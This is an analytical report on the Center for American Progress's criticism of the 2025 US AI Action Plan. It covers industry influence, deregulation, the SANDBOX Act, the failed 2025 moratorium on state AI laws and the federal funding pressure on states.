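# The Center for American Progress's critique of the 2025 US AI Action Plan

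## The AI Action Plan and CAP's response to it

"Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" is a 28-page policy document that the White House published on 23 July 2025. It recommends more than 90 federal actions on artificial intelligence, with the declared aim of American dominance of the technology. The Center for American Progress (CAP), a progressive policy institute in Washington, opposes much of the policy behind the plan. CAP wants binding federal rules on AI and wants states to stay free to write their own, while the plan leans against both.

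### From Biden's order to Trump's plan

In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the safe and trustworthy development of AI. An executive order binds federal agencies but cannot make or repeal a statute. Biden's order required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. It also directed agencies to work on technical standards, privacy, and discrimination by automated systems.

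Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which gave his advisers 180 days to produce an action plan. Georgetown University's technology policy center, CSET, names three authors: Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy; David Sacks, the president's special adviser for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser. According to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*, the main staff drafter was Dean Ball, then a senior adviser in the science office.

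That office had asked the public in February 2025 what the plan should contain. The free-market R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*, which welcomed the plan, quotes the office as asking which actions would sustain American dominance and ensure that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements do not hamper private sector AI innovation". That wording invites people to name rules they want removed.

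The call for comments was open to anyone and drew more than 10,000 responses. Just Security, a law and policy journal, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among those who wrote before the 15 March deadline, along with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, and the News/Media Alliance, which represents publishers. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, also sent comments. On the eve of the plan's release, its *Hopes and Fears for President Trump's AI Action Plan* set out what the plan "could still get right". CAP later cited the companies' submissions as evidence of who wanted state AI laws set aside.

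Trump presented the plan at a Washington summit hosted by the Hill and Valley Forum, which brings together technology investors and politicians, and the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts.

### What the plan recommends and what the orders command

The plan has three pillars. "Accelerate AI Innovation" covers removing federal rules that slow AI down, supporting open-source models, retraining workers, and using AI in government. It also includes recommendations on deepfakes, testing AI systems, and interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its output. "Build American AI Infrastructure" covers data centers, the electricity to run them, chip factories, and cybersecurity. "Lead in International AI Diplomacy and Security" covers selling American AI to allies, keeping advanced chips from rivals, testing frontier models (the most capable at the time) for national security risks, and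 biosecurity.

Tech Policy Press (2025) reported that the plan deepened the split with the Biden administration's focus on AI safety. That is a fair description of the plan's emphasis, but the plan still addressed risk. The summary in *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies, includes evaluations, interpretability and biosecurity among the plan's priorities.

Parts of the plan were also less partisan than its launch. In December 2024, a House task force led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu had published 89 recommendations on AI. The House Science Committee (2026) found that many of these align with the plan, including those on computing power for researchers, AI education in schools, and better evaluations. Someone could criticize the plan's approach to regulation without objecting to any of these measures.

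The plan has no legal force of its own. In its introduction the White House (2025) gives the objective as to "articulate policy recommendations" that the administration can deliver. An agency that ignores one of them breaks no law. The three executive orders that Trump signed the same day are different, because they bind the agencies they address:

- "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" sets conditions on the language models that agencies may buy.
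- "Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure" tells agencies to speed up environmental reviews and permits for large data centers, and to make federal land available for them.
- "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack" has the Commerce Department set up a program to sell complete packages abroad, from chips to models and applications.

The law firm Latham & Watkins told its clients that these orders require further rulemaking on procurement, infrastructure and exports. It also expected the plan, if agencies carried it out, to put substantive new obligations on AI developers, especially those with federal contracts. A company that sells to the government could face more requirements in its contracts even as general regulation decreases, despite the plan's reputation as purely deregulatory.

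The American Action Forum, a center-right policy institute, judged that the plan's influence would stay limited without federal legislation. This is right about general duties on private companies, since an executive order cannot create them on its own. An order alone also cannot override a state's AI law. Overriding state law with federal law, known as preemption, requires an act of Congress or a rule that an agency issues under one.

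Congress has already given federal agencies a good deal of power. They buy software, issue permits, and award some grants at their own discretion. A recommendation about any of these can have effects without a vote in Congress. In its most disputed passage, the plan recommends that agencies consider a state's AI rules when they award these discretionary grants.

The administration issued more orders after July. The government's page on the plan, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, lists orders on a scientific research program called the Genesis Mission (24 November 2025), a national policy framework for AI (11 December 2025), and advanced AI innovation and security (2 June 2026). Critics of the plan in July 2025 were therefore responding to intentions, some of which the administration later turned into orders.

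### CAP's positions before July 2025

CAP clearly leans Democratic, though it describes itself as independent and nonpartisan. Adam Conner, the vice president who leads its technology policy work, has worked for Democrats himself, on John Kerry's 2004 presidential campaign and for Mark Warner's political committee. He also has firsthand experience of how technology companies influence policy, a subject CAP writes about. According to his CAP biography, he founded Facebook's Washington office in 2007, spent seven years on the company's privacy and public policy team, and was later the first Washington employee of Slack, the workplace messaging company.

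In 2023 Conner wrote a report asking Biden for an executive order on AI that would implement the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a nonbinding White House paper from 2022. The Blueprint has five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. Algorithmic discrimination occurs when an automated system unjustifiably treats a protected group worse, for example in hiring or lending. The Center for American Progress (CAP) called such an order the "natural next step". CAP did not join the calls in spring 2023 for a pause in AI development. It thought companies' incentives made a pause unlikely, and that a pause would not address the dangers unless the government had a plan of action.

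Also in 2023, Conner and Megan Shahi, CAP's director of technology policy, answered a request from Biden's science office for advice on a national AI strategy. They asked for an "all-of-government approach" that would combine executive action with new legislation and goals for the public and private sectors. Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed that October, named the Blueprint as a step to build on but did not turn the five principles into enforceable rights.

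In February 2024 a Center for American Progress (CAP) report urged developers of generative AI and businesses that deploy it to safeguard their systems and do more to address the risks of third-party use. On 17 June 2024 CAP and Governing for Impact, a group that works on federal regulation, published *Taking Further Agency Action on AI*. Congress had passed no general AI law, and the two groups did not want to wait for one. Their report reviewed the statutes that agencies already administer and explained how agencies could use them to regulate AI.

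The AI Action Plan also works through agencies and their existing authority, but it asks them to find and remove rules that hold AI back. *Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* (Iyer, 2025) puts this task first among the plan's key elements. CAP and the White House largely agreed that a president may steer AI policy through the agencies, but they disagreed about the direction that policy should take.

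In January 2025 it became clear that CAP's approach had a weakness, because a new president can quickly revoke a predecessor's orders. That spring, CAP turned to protections that do not depend on who is president. In April its staff pressed Congress for a federal privacy law, and in May and June they published a series of articles against a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. In one, dated 13 June, they warned that the moratorium would stop states from dealing with harms such as algorithmic discrimination. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it from the budget bill on 1 July, three weeks before the AI Action Plan came out.

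### CAP's response to the plan

No text of a CAP response to the plan from July 2025 has been found. CAP may not have issued one, and if it did, the title, authors, form and thesis are unknown.

There are some signs that CAP published no long analysis of the plan. Nicole Alvarez, a senior policy analyst, wrote or co-wrote most of CAP's articles on the moratorium. Her CAP publication list shows nothing between 27 June 2025 and 25 August, when she published a report on the government's use of personal data. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025), published on 19 November, is CAP's fullest later statement on state AI laws. Its endnotes cite seven earlier CAP publications, none of them about the plan, though a full analysis from July would have been an obvious thing to cite. This evidence is only suggestive, and it doesn't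 rule out a short press statement, which Conner or another colleague could have written and which might well have gone unmentioned.

CAP's use of the word "industry-driven" dates from four months after the plan's release, when Alvarez applied it to the push for a moratorium or for preemption. Fortune (2025) reported that on 22 July, the day before the release, more than 100 groups had already signed a resolution against Trump's embrace of "industry-driven AI policy". The groups, which included labor unions, parents' groups and privacy advocates, called for a "People's AI Action Plan" instead. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, helped lead the effort.

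Alvarez cites the plan's criticism of "states with burdensome AI regulations" as evidence that the administration shares the industry's wish to be rid of state laws. She cites the comments that companies submitted while the White House was preparing the plan as evidence of what the industry wanted. She does not claim that industry drove the whole plan, and she does not go through its recommendations or judge it as a whole.

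In the November report, Alvarez argues that Congress should set a federal floor of protections, starting with bans on the most dangerous uses of AI, and leave states free to go further. She accepts that preemption can be appropriate when it is narrow and comes with strong federal safeguards, but she objects to removing state protections without replacing them. Some smaller AI firms also want relief from differing state laws, but she thinks large technology companies would gain at least as much.

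CAP later responded to related policies individually. *President Trump's AI National Policy Executive Order Is an Unambiguous Threat* called the executive order of 11 December 2025 a "legally unjustifiable incursion into the rights of states". A 22 September 2026 report by Alvarez and Conner criticized the SANDBOX Act, a bill from Senator Ted Cruz that would let AI companies seek relief from federal rules they find obstructive. The bill is named after the regulatory sandbox, an arrangement that lets a company test a product while some rules are waived or relaxed. The AI Action Plan also recommends sandboxes.

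On 6 August 2026 the Center for American Progress published an article in which Conner objected to power that the government was exercising over AI companies without admitting it. He argued that the administration had created a "de facto licensing system" for frontier models, under a framework that was voluntary "in name only". The article is inconsistent with the view that the think tank simply wants more federal control.

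Each of these documents addresses a particular moratorium, order, bill or framework rather than the plan as a whole. They clearly show CAP's views on state laws and on waiving federal rules, but they are not evidence that CAP objected to the plan's proposals on biosecurity or on computing power for researchers.

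## Whether the plan was written for the AI industry

No July 2025 statement from CAP was available for this report, so the accusation that the AI industry wrote the AI Action Plan comes from other groups. Part of the accusation can be checked, because several AI companies published the requests they sent to the White House in March.

### The People's AI Action Plan

The People's AI Action Plan is a short statement of aims, such as shared prosperity and a sustainable future, and leaves detailed policies to the more than 90 organizations that launched it. The AI Now Institute's directors, Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak, announced it on the eve of the White House plan's release and described the White House plan as "written by Big Tech interests". The coalition pointed to the industry's lobbying, the "wishlist" that companies had submitted, and the drafters' ties to Silicon Valley and venture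 capital.

Those are reasons to expect a plan that favors industry, but the coalition could offer only an expectation before the text was public. Kak told Fortune she expected the plan to come "straight from Big Tech's mouth". Her point about the drafters has some force, since David Sacks, one of the three named authors, is a venture capitalist. Sacks describes his position as a middle road of "techno-realism", distinct from that of the Trump backers who want AI to advance with minimal regulation.

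CAP is not on the coalition's launch list, which includes the Center for Democracy & Technology, Public Knowledge and the Service Employees International Union. The coalition later grew to more than 130 groups, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *People's AI Action Plan* (2025), so CAP may have joined afterwards. The launch list alone, however, is not grounds for attributing the coalition's statements to CAP.

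### What the companies asked for

OpenAI wanted the administration to declare that training AI models on copyrighted material is fair use, the doctrine that permits some uses of a work without the owner's consent. Google's comments largely echoed OpenAI's, according to ETCentric's *OpenAI and Google Press for Relief on Copyright, State Laws* (2025). The plan contains no recommendation on copyright. Engadget's *Everyone's a loser in Trump's AI Action Plan*, an article hostile to the plan, says that apart from copyright, the major companies got nearly everything they asked for.

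OpenAI did better with its request about how the federal government should deal with AI companies. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI proposed a partnership on a "purely voluntary and optional basis" as an alternative to burdensome state laws. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) calls for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, to evaluate frontier models "in partnership with frontier AI developers", but does not require developers to hand over their models. OpenAI got less on state laws, because the plan would steer some federal money away from states with burdensome rules but leave those rules in place.

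The companies disagreed about exports, so the White House could not have satisfied them all. Anthropic asked for tighter controls on computing hardware and singled out the H20, a chip Nvidia was selling to China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025). OpenAI wanted more permissive export rules. Google wanted any new rules to avoid "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers", according to Just Security's summary of its comments.

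The White House gave each side something. It proposed to sell complete packages of American AI to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", which suits companies that want to sell abroad. It also proposed location checks on advanced chips, closer monitoring for chips diverted to rivals, and new controls on components of chipmaking machines. These measures would enforce existing limits on chips and extend those on chipmaking equipment. They would not stop sales of the H20, which the plan never mentions.

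Jones (2025) reported in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* that Anthropic's other main request was for the government to oversee the testing of models for national security risks. The plan includes this, as well as the faster permits for data centers and power plants that the company supported. After the release, Anthropic noted that many of the recommendations reflected its comments, and added that strict export controls and transparency standards for AI development "remain crucial next steps". The plan has no such transparency standards, so a leading AI company was asking for more regulation than the White House wanted to impose.

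A match between a request and a recommendation does not prove much about who wrote the plan. By that standard, the think tank IFP would have as good a claim to authorship as OpenAI. IFP also sent comments, asking for support for open-source AI, research on reliability and security, government evaluations of American and foreign models, and better enforcement of export controls, and all of these are in the plan.

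The plan can also resemble the companies' requests because companies ask for what officials already want. Trump had ordered deregulation across the government on 31 January 2025, weeks before the companies wrote. OpenAI's letter, signed by Lehane (2025), opens with a quotation from Trump's executive order on AI. A company that frames its requests in the president's words will find some of them in his plan even if it persuaded no one. A refused request does not show a lack of influence either. The White House may have said nothing about copyright simply because the courts were already considering fair use. Drafts, records of meetings or passages copied from a company's letter would be much better evidence of influence, and the coalition's announcement cites none.

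The administration's response to requests it disliked is more telling. New America, a think tank, argued that people will not adopt AI they do not trust, and that trust depends on systems being safe, effective and fair. It asked the White House to maintain the existing commitment to fairness. The White House instead recommended removing diversity, equity and inclusion from federal guidance on AI risk. None of the company requests described above explains that decision, which seems to reflect the administration's own politics.

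### The federal rules the plan would loosen

The charge of favoritism is stronger against the plan's opening recommendations, which aim to cut red tape. They direct the White House science office to ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hinder AI. The White House budget office would then work with every agency to "identify, revise, or repeal" regulations, guidance documents, policy statements and agreements between agencies that "unnecessarily" hinder AI development or deployment.

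Under the plan, agencies are to look for rules that burden AI, but no recommendation has them look for harms that existing rules fail to cover. Axios (2025) concluded that the plan gives industry "the green light to move as rapidly as it wants". That overstates the immediate effect, since every rule stays in force until an agency changes it, but it fairly describes the plan's direction.

The White House recommends a review of all investigations begun under Biden by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. The review would ensure that they do not rest on theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation". The White House also recommends reviewing the FTC's final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, and seeking to change or set aside any that place such a burden on AI innovation. This second review has no date limit, so it also covers settlements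 from earlier administrations.

Latham & Watkins linked the recommendation to Operation AI Comply, a campaign the FTC announced in September 2024 against companies that used AI to deceive consumers or made false claims about the AI in their products. It is hard to see how stopping such deception burdens innovation, but the word "unduly" would let the commission either keep those cases or drop them. *Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025), published by EPIC, a privacy group in the People's AI Action Plan coalition, accuses the administration of ignoring well-documented harms from an unregulated industry.

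The White House proposes to shorten environmental review for data centers. The National Environmental Policy Act requires an agency to study a project's environmental effects before approving it, unless the project belongs to a category that normally has no significant effect. The plan calls for new exempt categories for data centers. It also suggests exploring a nationwide Clean Water Act permit that developers could use without notifying the government before they build. It recommends "streamlining or reducing" regulations under the clean air, clean water and toxic cleanup laws.

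AI companies, builders and energy suppliers would gain from all this, while any extra pollution would affect the people who live nearby. On 19 November 2026, the Senate passed a broad permitting bill of its own. Five days later, the Center for Progressive Reform published *From Data Centers to Silencing Community Voices* (Gumm 2026), which called the bill a bad deal and its fate in the House uncertain. More than 120 legal scholars had signed a letter asking the House to amend it significantly or vote it down.

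Supporters of the plan reply that lighter rules serve the public. The Consumer Choice Center's *Trump AI plan unlocks consumer benefits for the next tech revolution* argues that consumers would benefit most, because existing rules hold back products they would use. Supporters also argue that lighter rules help competition. In the plan's introduction, the White House quotes Vice President JD Vance's warning that onerous regulation would "unfairly benefit incumbents", presumably because large companies can better afford to comply. In the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), Brent Gardner of Americans for Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group, praised the plan for empowering small business owners.

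The argument that the plan supports competition has some merit. The White House says in the plan that anyone who needs large-scale computing must often sign long contracts with the biggest cloud companies, which most academics and many startups cannot afford. It proposes a market where they could buy computing power the way traders buy commodities. It also backs open models, which startups can adapt without depending on a closed provider. If the largest companies had dictated the plan, it probably would not include either measure.

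The argument about consumers is weaker, partly because the White House concedes elsewhere in the plan that distrust and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards", as well as complex regulation, slow the adoption of AI in fields such as health care. Repealing rules does nothing to reduce distrust and may well increase it. The plan could also hurt companies. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Engadget that it would leave both companies and states in "extraordinary regulatory uncertainty".

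### From the plan's sandboxes to the SANDBOX Act

The plan's recommendation on regulatory sandboxes is two sentences long. It proposes places where researchers and companies can "rapidly deploy and test AI tools" if they commit to sharing data and results openly. Regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration and the Securities and Exchange Commission would make this possible, but the recommendation does not name any rule for them to waive.

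Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, put forward a much more definite scheme on 10 September 2025. He unveiled the SANDBOX Act on the day of a committee hearing about the AI Action Plan, as Hendrix and Lennett (2025), in *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes SANDBOX Act to Waive Federal Regulations*, reported. The only witness was Michael Kratsios, whose White House science office would run the program. A waiver would go through these steps:

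1. The science office sets up the program within a year, according to Congress.wiki.
2. A company applies for relief from particular federal rules. It has to explain how its project benefits consumers or the economy, what could go wrong, and how it would reduce those risks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules*.
3. The agencies responsible for the rules review the application. If an agency suggests changes, the company has 60 days to revise and the agency up to 60 more to respond. If an agency misses its deadline, the science office must presume that it has no objection, as LegisLetter's *S. 2750* explains.
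4. If an agency refuses, the company can appeal to the science office, which has the final say, according to Lawfare.
5. The waiver takes effect once the science office provides a written agreement, within 45 days of approval. It lasts two years, and the company can renew it four times, for ten years in all.
6. During that time the company must disclose that it is in the sandbox and report harmful incidents within 72 hours.

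The whole program would expire after 12 years unless Congress renewed it.

In *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, a September 2026 report from the Center for American Progress, Alvarez and Conner argue that the bill uses innovation to disguise "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation". James Goodwin of the Center for Progressive Reform had made a similar criticism a year earlier in *The Rise of OIRA 2.0* (2025). He objected that the science office could give individual businesses "nearly limitless exemptions" with little oversight, and that a president could use such exemptions as political favors.

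Cruz responded, according to IAPP, that a sandbox "is not a free pass" and that people using AI "still have to follow the same laws as everyone else". The James Madison Institute, which supports the bill, says that participants get no immunity from consumer liability laws and immediately lose their protection if they fail to report an incident. It also says that Congress keeps full authority over regulation.

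Cruz is right that an injured customer could still sue, but he is wrong about the waived rules themselves, since the bill's purpose is to exempt some companies from rules that bind their competitors. A lawsuit also comes after the harm, while many regulations exist to prevent it. The duty to report incidents has a gap too. The bill's text, in AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025), defines economic damage as "tangible, physical harm to the property or assets of a consumer", which would not cover a job lost to a biased hiring program. The company would probably have to report that loss only if the bias also counted as an unfair or deceptive trade practice.

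Steps three and four support CAP's objection most strongly. An overworked agency could lose its chance to decide by missing a deadline, and a political office in the White House could overrule an agency that had studied the risks and refused. The plan has neither feature and leaves sandboxes to the regulators, so someone could accept the plan's version and still reject Cruz's.

As of about November 2025, Congress.wiki showed no progress on the bill beyond its introduction. CAP was still campaigning against it ten months later.

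## Federal pressure on state AI laws

The AI Action Plan makes two recommendations about state AI rules, one involving grants and the other involving the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone networks, broadcasting and the airwaves. CAP had opposed a blunter measure, a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, in the spring of 2025, and most of its arguments on the subject date from then.

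### The grant review and the FCC review

Under the plan, which AGORA reproduces, the White House budget office works with every agency that runs an AI-related discretionary funding program. Before making an award, the agency considers the state's "AI regulatory climate" and limits the money if the state's rules "may hinder the effectiveness of that funding or award". These steps must be "consistent with applicable law", so an agency cannot apply a test that Congress has ruled out.

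Read literally, the recommendation is narrow, because a state's rules have to get in the way of the particular award. A state that restricts automated hiring might lose a grant for testing hiring software, but the recommendation doesn't justify cutting its grant for crop research. But "may hinder" is a low bar, and the White House didn't name the programs or state laws it had in mind. In Bloomberg Government's *Trump Plan Thwarting State AI Laws to Spur Preemption Fights* (2025), Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI called the recommendation "pretty narrow" if agencies apply it only to money that is really for AI, but "a much larger cudgel" if they include broadband grants.

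The White House added that states should remain free to adopt "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". It did not define "prudent", so the agencies that distribute the money would decide which laws qualify. Eric Null of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Bloomberg Government that Colorado's broad law on biased algorithms would probably fail such a review. The outcome is harder to predict for a narrow law like Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI copies of their voices.

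The second recommendation asks the FCC to evaluate whether state AI rules interfere with its duties and powers under the Communications Act of 1934. FCC Chairman Brendan Carr welcomed the plan on the day of its release in *Carr Applauds President Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025). An evaluation would not change any law, but *White House Releases America's AI Action Plan*, from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, describes the recommendation as a hint that preemptive rules or lawsuits might follow.

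The FCC would have little legal basis for challenging state AI laws. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told StateScoop that the 1934 act covers services such as landlines and cellular airwaves, and that the FCC could not preempt state AI laws even if they did interfere with its work. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, thought the FCC might have grounds to act in two areas that most state AI laws don't address. It might object to state rules on labeling AI-generated election ads, since it regulates broadcast advertising, and it might oppose state limits on where companies put telecommunications equipment.

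Preemption, which neither recommendation proposes, would prevent a state from enforcing its law. A funding condition lets the state choose between keeping its law and receiving the money. How free that choice is depends on the amount of money, which was the main issue in the fight over the moratorium.

### The 2025 moratorium

The House Energy and Commerce Committee released its part of the budget bill on 11 May 2025 and approved it three days later. One clause barred states for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models" and related systems. The committee had held no hearing on the clause. The full House passed the bill that month.

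In the Senate, Ted Cruz proposed nearly the same freeze but dropped the House's exemption for criminal laws. The Byrd rule keeps provisions with no real effect on the budget out of bills that the Senate can pass by a simple majority, so on 25 June his committee released a version that tied the freeze to federal funding. It renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause" and added $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, a federal program that pays states to extend high-speed internet. Cruz described the pause as a condition that states would accept voluntarily if they wanted part of the $500 million.

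Conner and Alvarez read the draft differently. In *The Senate’s AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), they argued that it could reach all $42.45 billion in the program, about 85 times the new money. Their argument rested on four pieces of the text:

- The ban on paying noncompliant states covered all amounts made available under "this section". That section is the statute that authorizes the whole of BEAD.
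- The ban applied to "expenditures" and to "subgrantees", the companies that build the networks. A state could therefore face the test again when it tried to spend money the government had already committed to it.
- A separate clause let the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, which runs BEAD, take back committed money from a state that broke the pause.
- Every state had to certify in its regular BEAD reports that it was complying, even if it wanted none of the $500 million.

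The agency also had a simpler form of leverage, because it still had to approve each state's final proposal before releasing most of the $42.45 billion it had committed. Conner and Alvarez thought it would probably withhold approval until a state accepted the pause. They pointed to a tweet in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that the bill "ends the chaos of 50 different state laws", which a voluntary program could do only if every state volunteered.

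Senate Democrats made the same argument. Axios' *State AI pause heads for Senate floor showdown* (2025) also reported that three Republican senators, Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul, had asked their leader to remove the pause. An opposing analysis on the Senate Commerce Committee's website used the example of Utah, a Republican state with $317 million of BEAD money at stake.

CAP was right that the draft was dangerously loose. After the Senate parliamentarian advised a rewrite, the Senate released new text on 27 June that, by CAP's account, fixed nearly every problem CAP had identified. Some doubt remained about one phrase in the appropriation. The threat to the full $42.45 billion had mostly gone by the time senators voted, so it would be wrong to say they rejected it.

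CAP also opposed the narrower version. Alvarez and Conner's *4 Reasons the Senate's AI Pause Should Be Opposed* (2025), last updated on 1 July, called it "an inappropriate use of infrastructure funding" because it still made states choose between broadband funding and their AI laws. Blackburn had meanwhile negotiated a five-year version with Cruz, then abandoned it, saying it could let large technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives".

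Opponents of the AI Action Plan often cite the Senate's 99–1 vote against a moratorium on state AI laws as proof that Congress had already rejected the plan's approach to the states. Venzke made this argument when the plan was released, in the statements Iyer collected. Alvarez was more careful in November 2025, writing that the moratorium failed because of how its drafters had changed it to fit the budget rules, and that the vote did not mean almost every senator opposed a ban on state AI laws.

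### CAP's case for the states

CAP's main objection was that the moratorium would remove protections without replacing them. Conner made this argument on 15 May 2025 in CAP's *The House Is Close To Passing a Moratorium on State Efforts*, and Alvarez repeated it that November. In CAP's *Congress Must Reject Effort To Block States from Regulating AI*, the press release for her report, she said a moratorium would freeze state progress "without offering any federal protections in return".

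Michael Richards, who directs policy at the technology center of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, argued that state attorneys general could still use ordinary consumer protection, privacy and discrimination laws against companies that misuse AI. He is right that the freeze would have left people some legal protection, but general laws work poorly when people don't know that software was involved. For example, patients may never learn that they have anything to complain about if health insurers don't disclose when they use AI in decisions about care. Texas had recently passed a law requiring that disclosure, and CAP listed it among those the freeze would block.

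CAP also argued that the moratorium was premature. In May, Conner counted only five state laws that set broad AI rules for private companies, and only Colorado's had drawn fierce criticism. By late June, CAP was citing a list from Public Citizen, a consumer group, of more than 170 state laws that the pause would probably override. Both figures can be right, since most of the 170 were narrow laws on subjects like deepfakes or government use of AI. The larger figure makes the loss from a moratorium look serious, but it also gives some support to companies that complain of a patchwork of state laws.

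Alvarez added in November that the moratorium's definitions could cover "virtually any computational tool". The moratorium would have blocked laws that "regulate" AI while permitting laws that "facilitate" it, although one law can do both. Private parties could have sued states over which category a law fell into. If the federal government alone could enforce such a ban, she thought, states would start asking it for permission before they legislated. That concern applies at least as well to the AI Action Plan, since a legislature that depends on federal grants cannot know how an agency will rate its bill.

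Her constitutional argument is less consistently persuasive. She relied on the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government. The argument is persuasive for rules about how states run their own institutions. One Texas court, for example, requires lawyers to certify that they have not used AI to invent evidence or citations, and it is hard to see what authority Congress has to suspend that rule. But Congress has broad power over interstate commerce, and it regularly overrides state rules for products that companies sell nationwide. The Tenth Amendment would not protect most state rules on commercial AI systems from a properly drafted federal law.

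On who would benefit from preemption, Conner cited IFP's database of comments on the AI Action Plan, in which 41 submissions asked for federal preemption of state AI laws. Google, Meta and OpenAI were among those asking, as were the Chamber and other trade groups. Alvarez added that large technology companies had often opposed federal privacy bills that would have given them a uniform national standard.

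Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had co-led the House task force on AI, replied that the moratorium was meant to help small companies, as IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reported. He has a point, because complying with 50 sets of rules is harder for a startup with one lawyer than for Google. Large companies would still gain a lot, since state laws on powerful models mostly target them. The industry was also divided. In its response to the plan, quoted by the National Law Review, Anthropic worried about a "burdensome patchwork" but opposed stopping states from acting "if the federal government fails to act", a position close to CAP's.

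In November Alvarez gave examples of the narrow preemption that CAP accepts. One was the Clean Air Act, which sets national standards and has let California go beyond them. The federal floor she proposed would work the same way. Her other examples were two privacy bills that would have overridden some state laws while preserving others on consumer protection and civil rights. She also approved of how precise the Internet Tax Freedom Act was, since it did little more than stop states from taxing internet access.

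A federal floor would only partly satisfy companies that want uniform rules, because they would still have to follow stricter state laws. CAP and its opponents disagree mainly on this point. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, Cruz's staff argued that no single state "should have the power to set AI rules for the entire country", as California can when companies build one product for every state. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Commends White House AI Action Plan* (2025) praised the plan for tackling "conflicting state-level laws".

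Conner answered that companies had shown no serious burden or conflicting court decisions, and that Congress usually acts once real conflicts appear. That argument was reasonable in May 2025, when few of the laws had taken effect, but it weakens as more states legislate. The Chamber's Sean Heather compared the United States with Europe, which he said would never let its member states regulate AI by themselves. The comparison does not support a moratorium well, because the European Union passed a common AI law with duties for companies, while the House proposed to remove the state rules before setting common ones.

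### Whether a president can set the condition

The federal government has long used money to change state laws. In 1984 Congress told states to raise the drinking age to 21 or lose 5 percent of certain highway funds. South Dakota sued, and in 1987 the Supreme Court upheld the law. The Court said that such a condition must be clear, relate to the purpose of the spending, and not amount to compulsion. In 2012 the Court found that Congress had compelled states by threatening to take away all their Medicaid money, more than a tenth of a typical state's budget, if they refused to expand the program.

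A condition on $500 million of new broadband money looks much more like the drinking-age law than the Medicaid threat, because a state could turn the money down and be no worse off. A condition on all BEAD funding would have been harder to defend, though BEAD is still much smaller than Medicaid. Cruz's condition was less related to the purpose of its funding than the drinking-age law was, since teenage drinking makes highways more dangerous, while a state's rules on AI in health insurance have no obvious bearing on its fiber-optic cables.

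The drinking-age precedent helps the AI Action Plan less than it helped Cruz, because Congress wrote the drinking-age condition, while agencies would add their own condition under the plan. Venzke argued that the president was "acting beyond any statute passed by Congress".

Whether that is right depends on what Congress left open in each program. If a statute tells an agency to fund the most promising AI projects, the agency can probably consider whether a state's law would keep a project from working. Goodman expected conditions on new money for data centers and power generation to survive a challenge. New conditions on grants that states have already accepted are harder to defend. Venzke compared a grant to a contract, in which a state has to "know what the terms of the deal are" when it signs. After Trump's order of December 2025, he said in E&E News' *Trump goes to war with states over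 AI* that the Supreme Court had made clear that a president may not change grant conditions "unilaterally and retroactively". That objection is sound, but it doesn't cover conditions announced before a state applies.

### From the December order to late 2026

In November 2025 Trump called for "one Federal Standard" for AI, and House Republicans considered putting preemption into the annual defense bill. On 11 December he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for BEAD broadband money not needed for building networks. The plan had covered only AI-related programs, so this was the broader funding threat that Arnold had warned about. The order also partly restored the broadband condition that the Senate had removed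 in July.

The law firm Cooley's *Showdown* explained that the order does not itself preempt state laws but mobilizes agencies that may try to override them. IA Magazine's *Trump Takes Aim at State Regulation of AI* said that the order did not give the Justice Department new powers or make state laws easier to challenge. The order might frighten some legislatures and provoke others. In a January 2026 article, the Center for American Progress predicted that the administration would use the order "to threaten and intimidate states", and said that the order broke promises to spare state laws on child safety and data centers.

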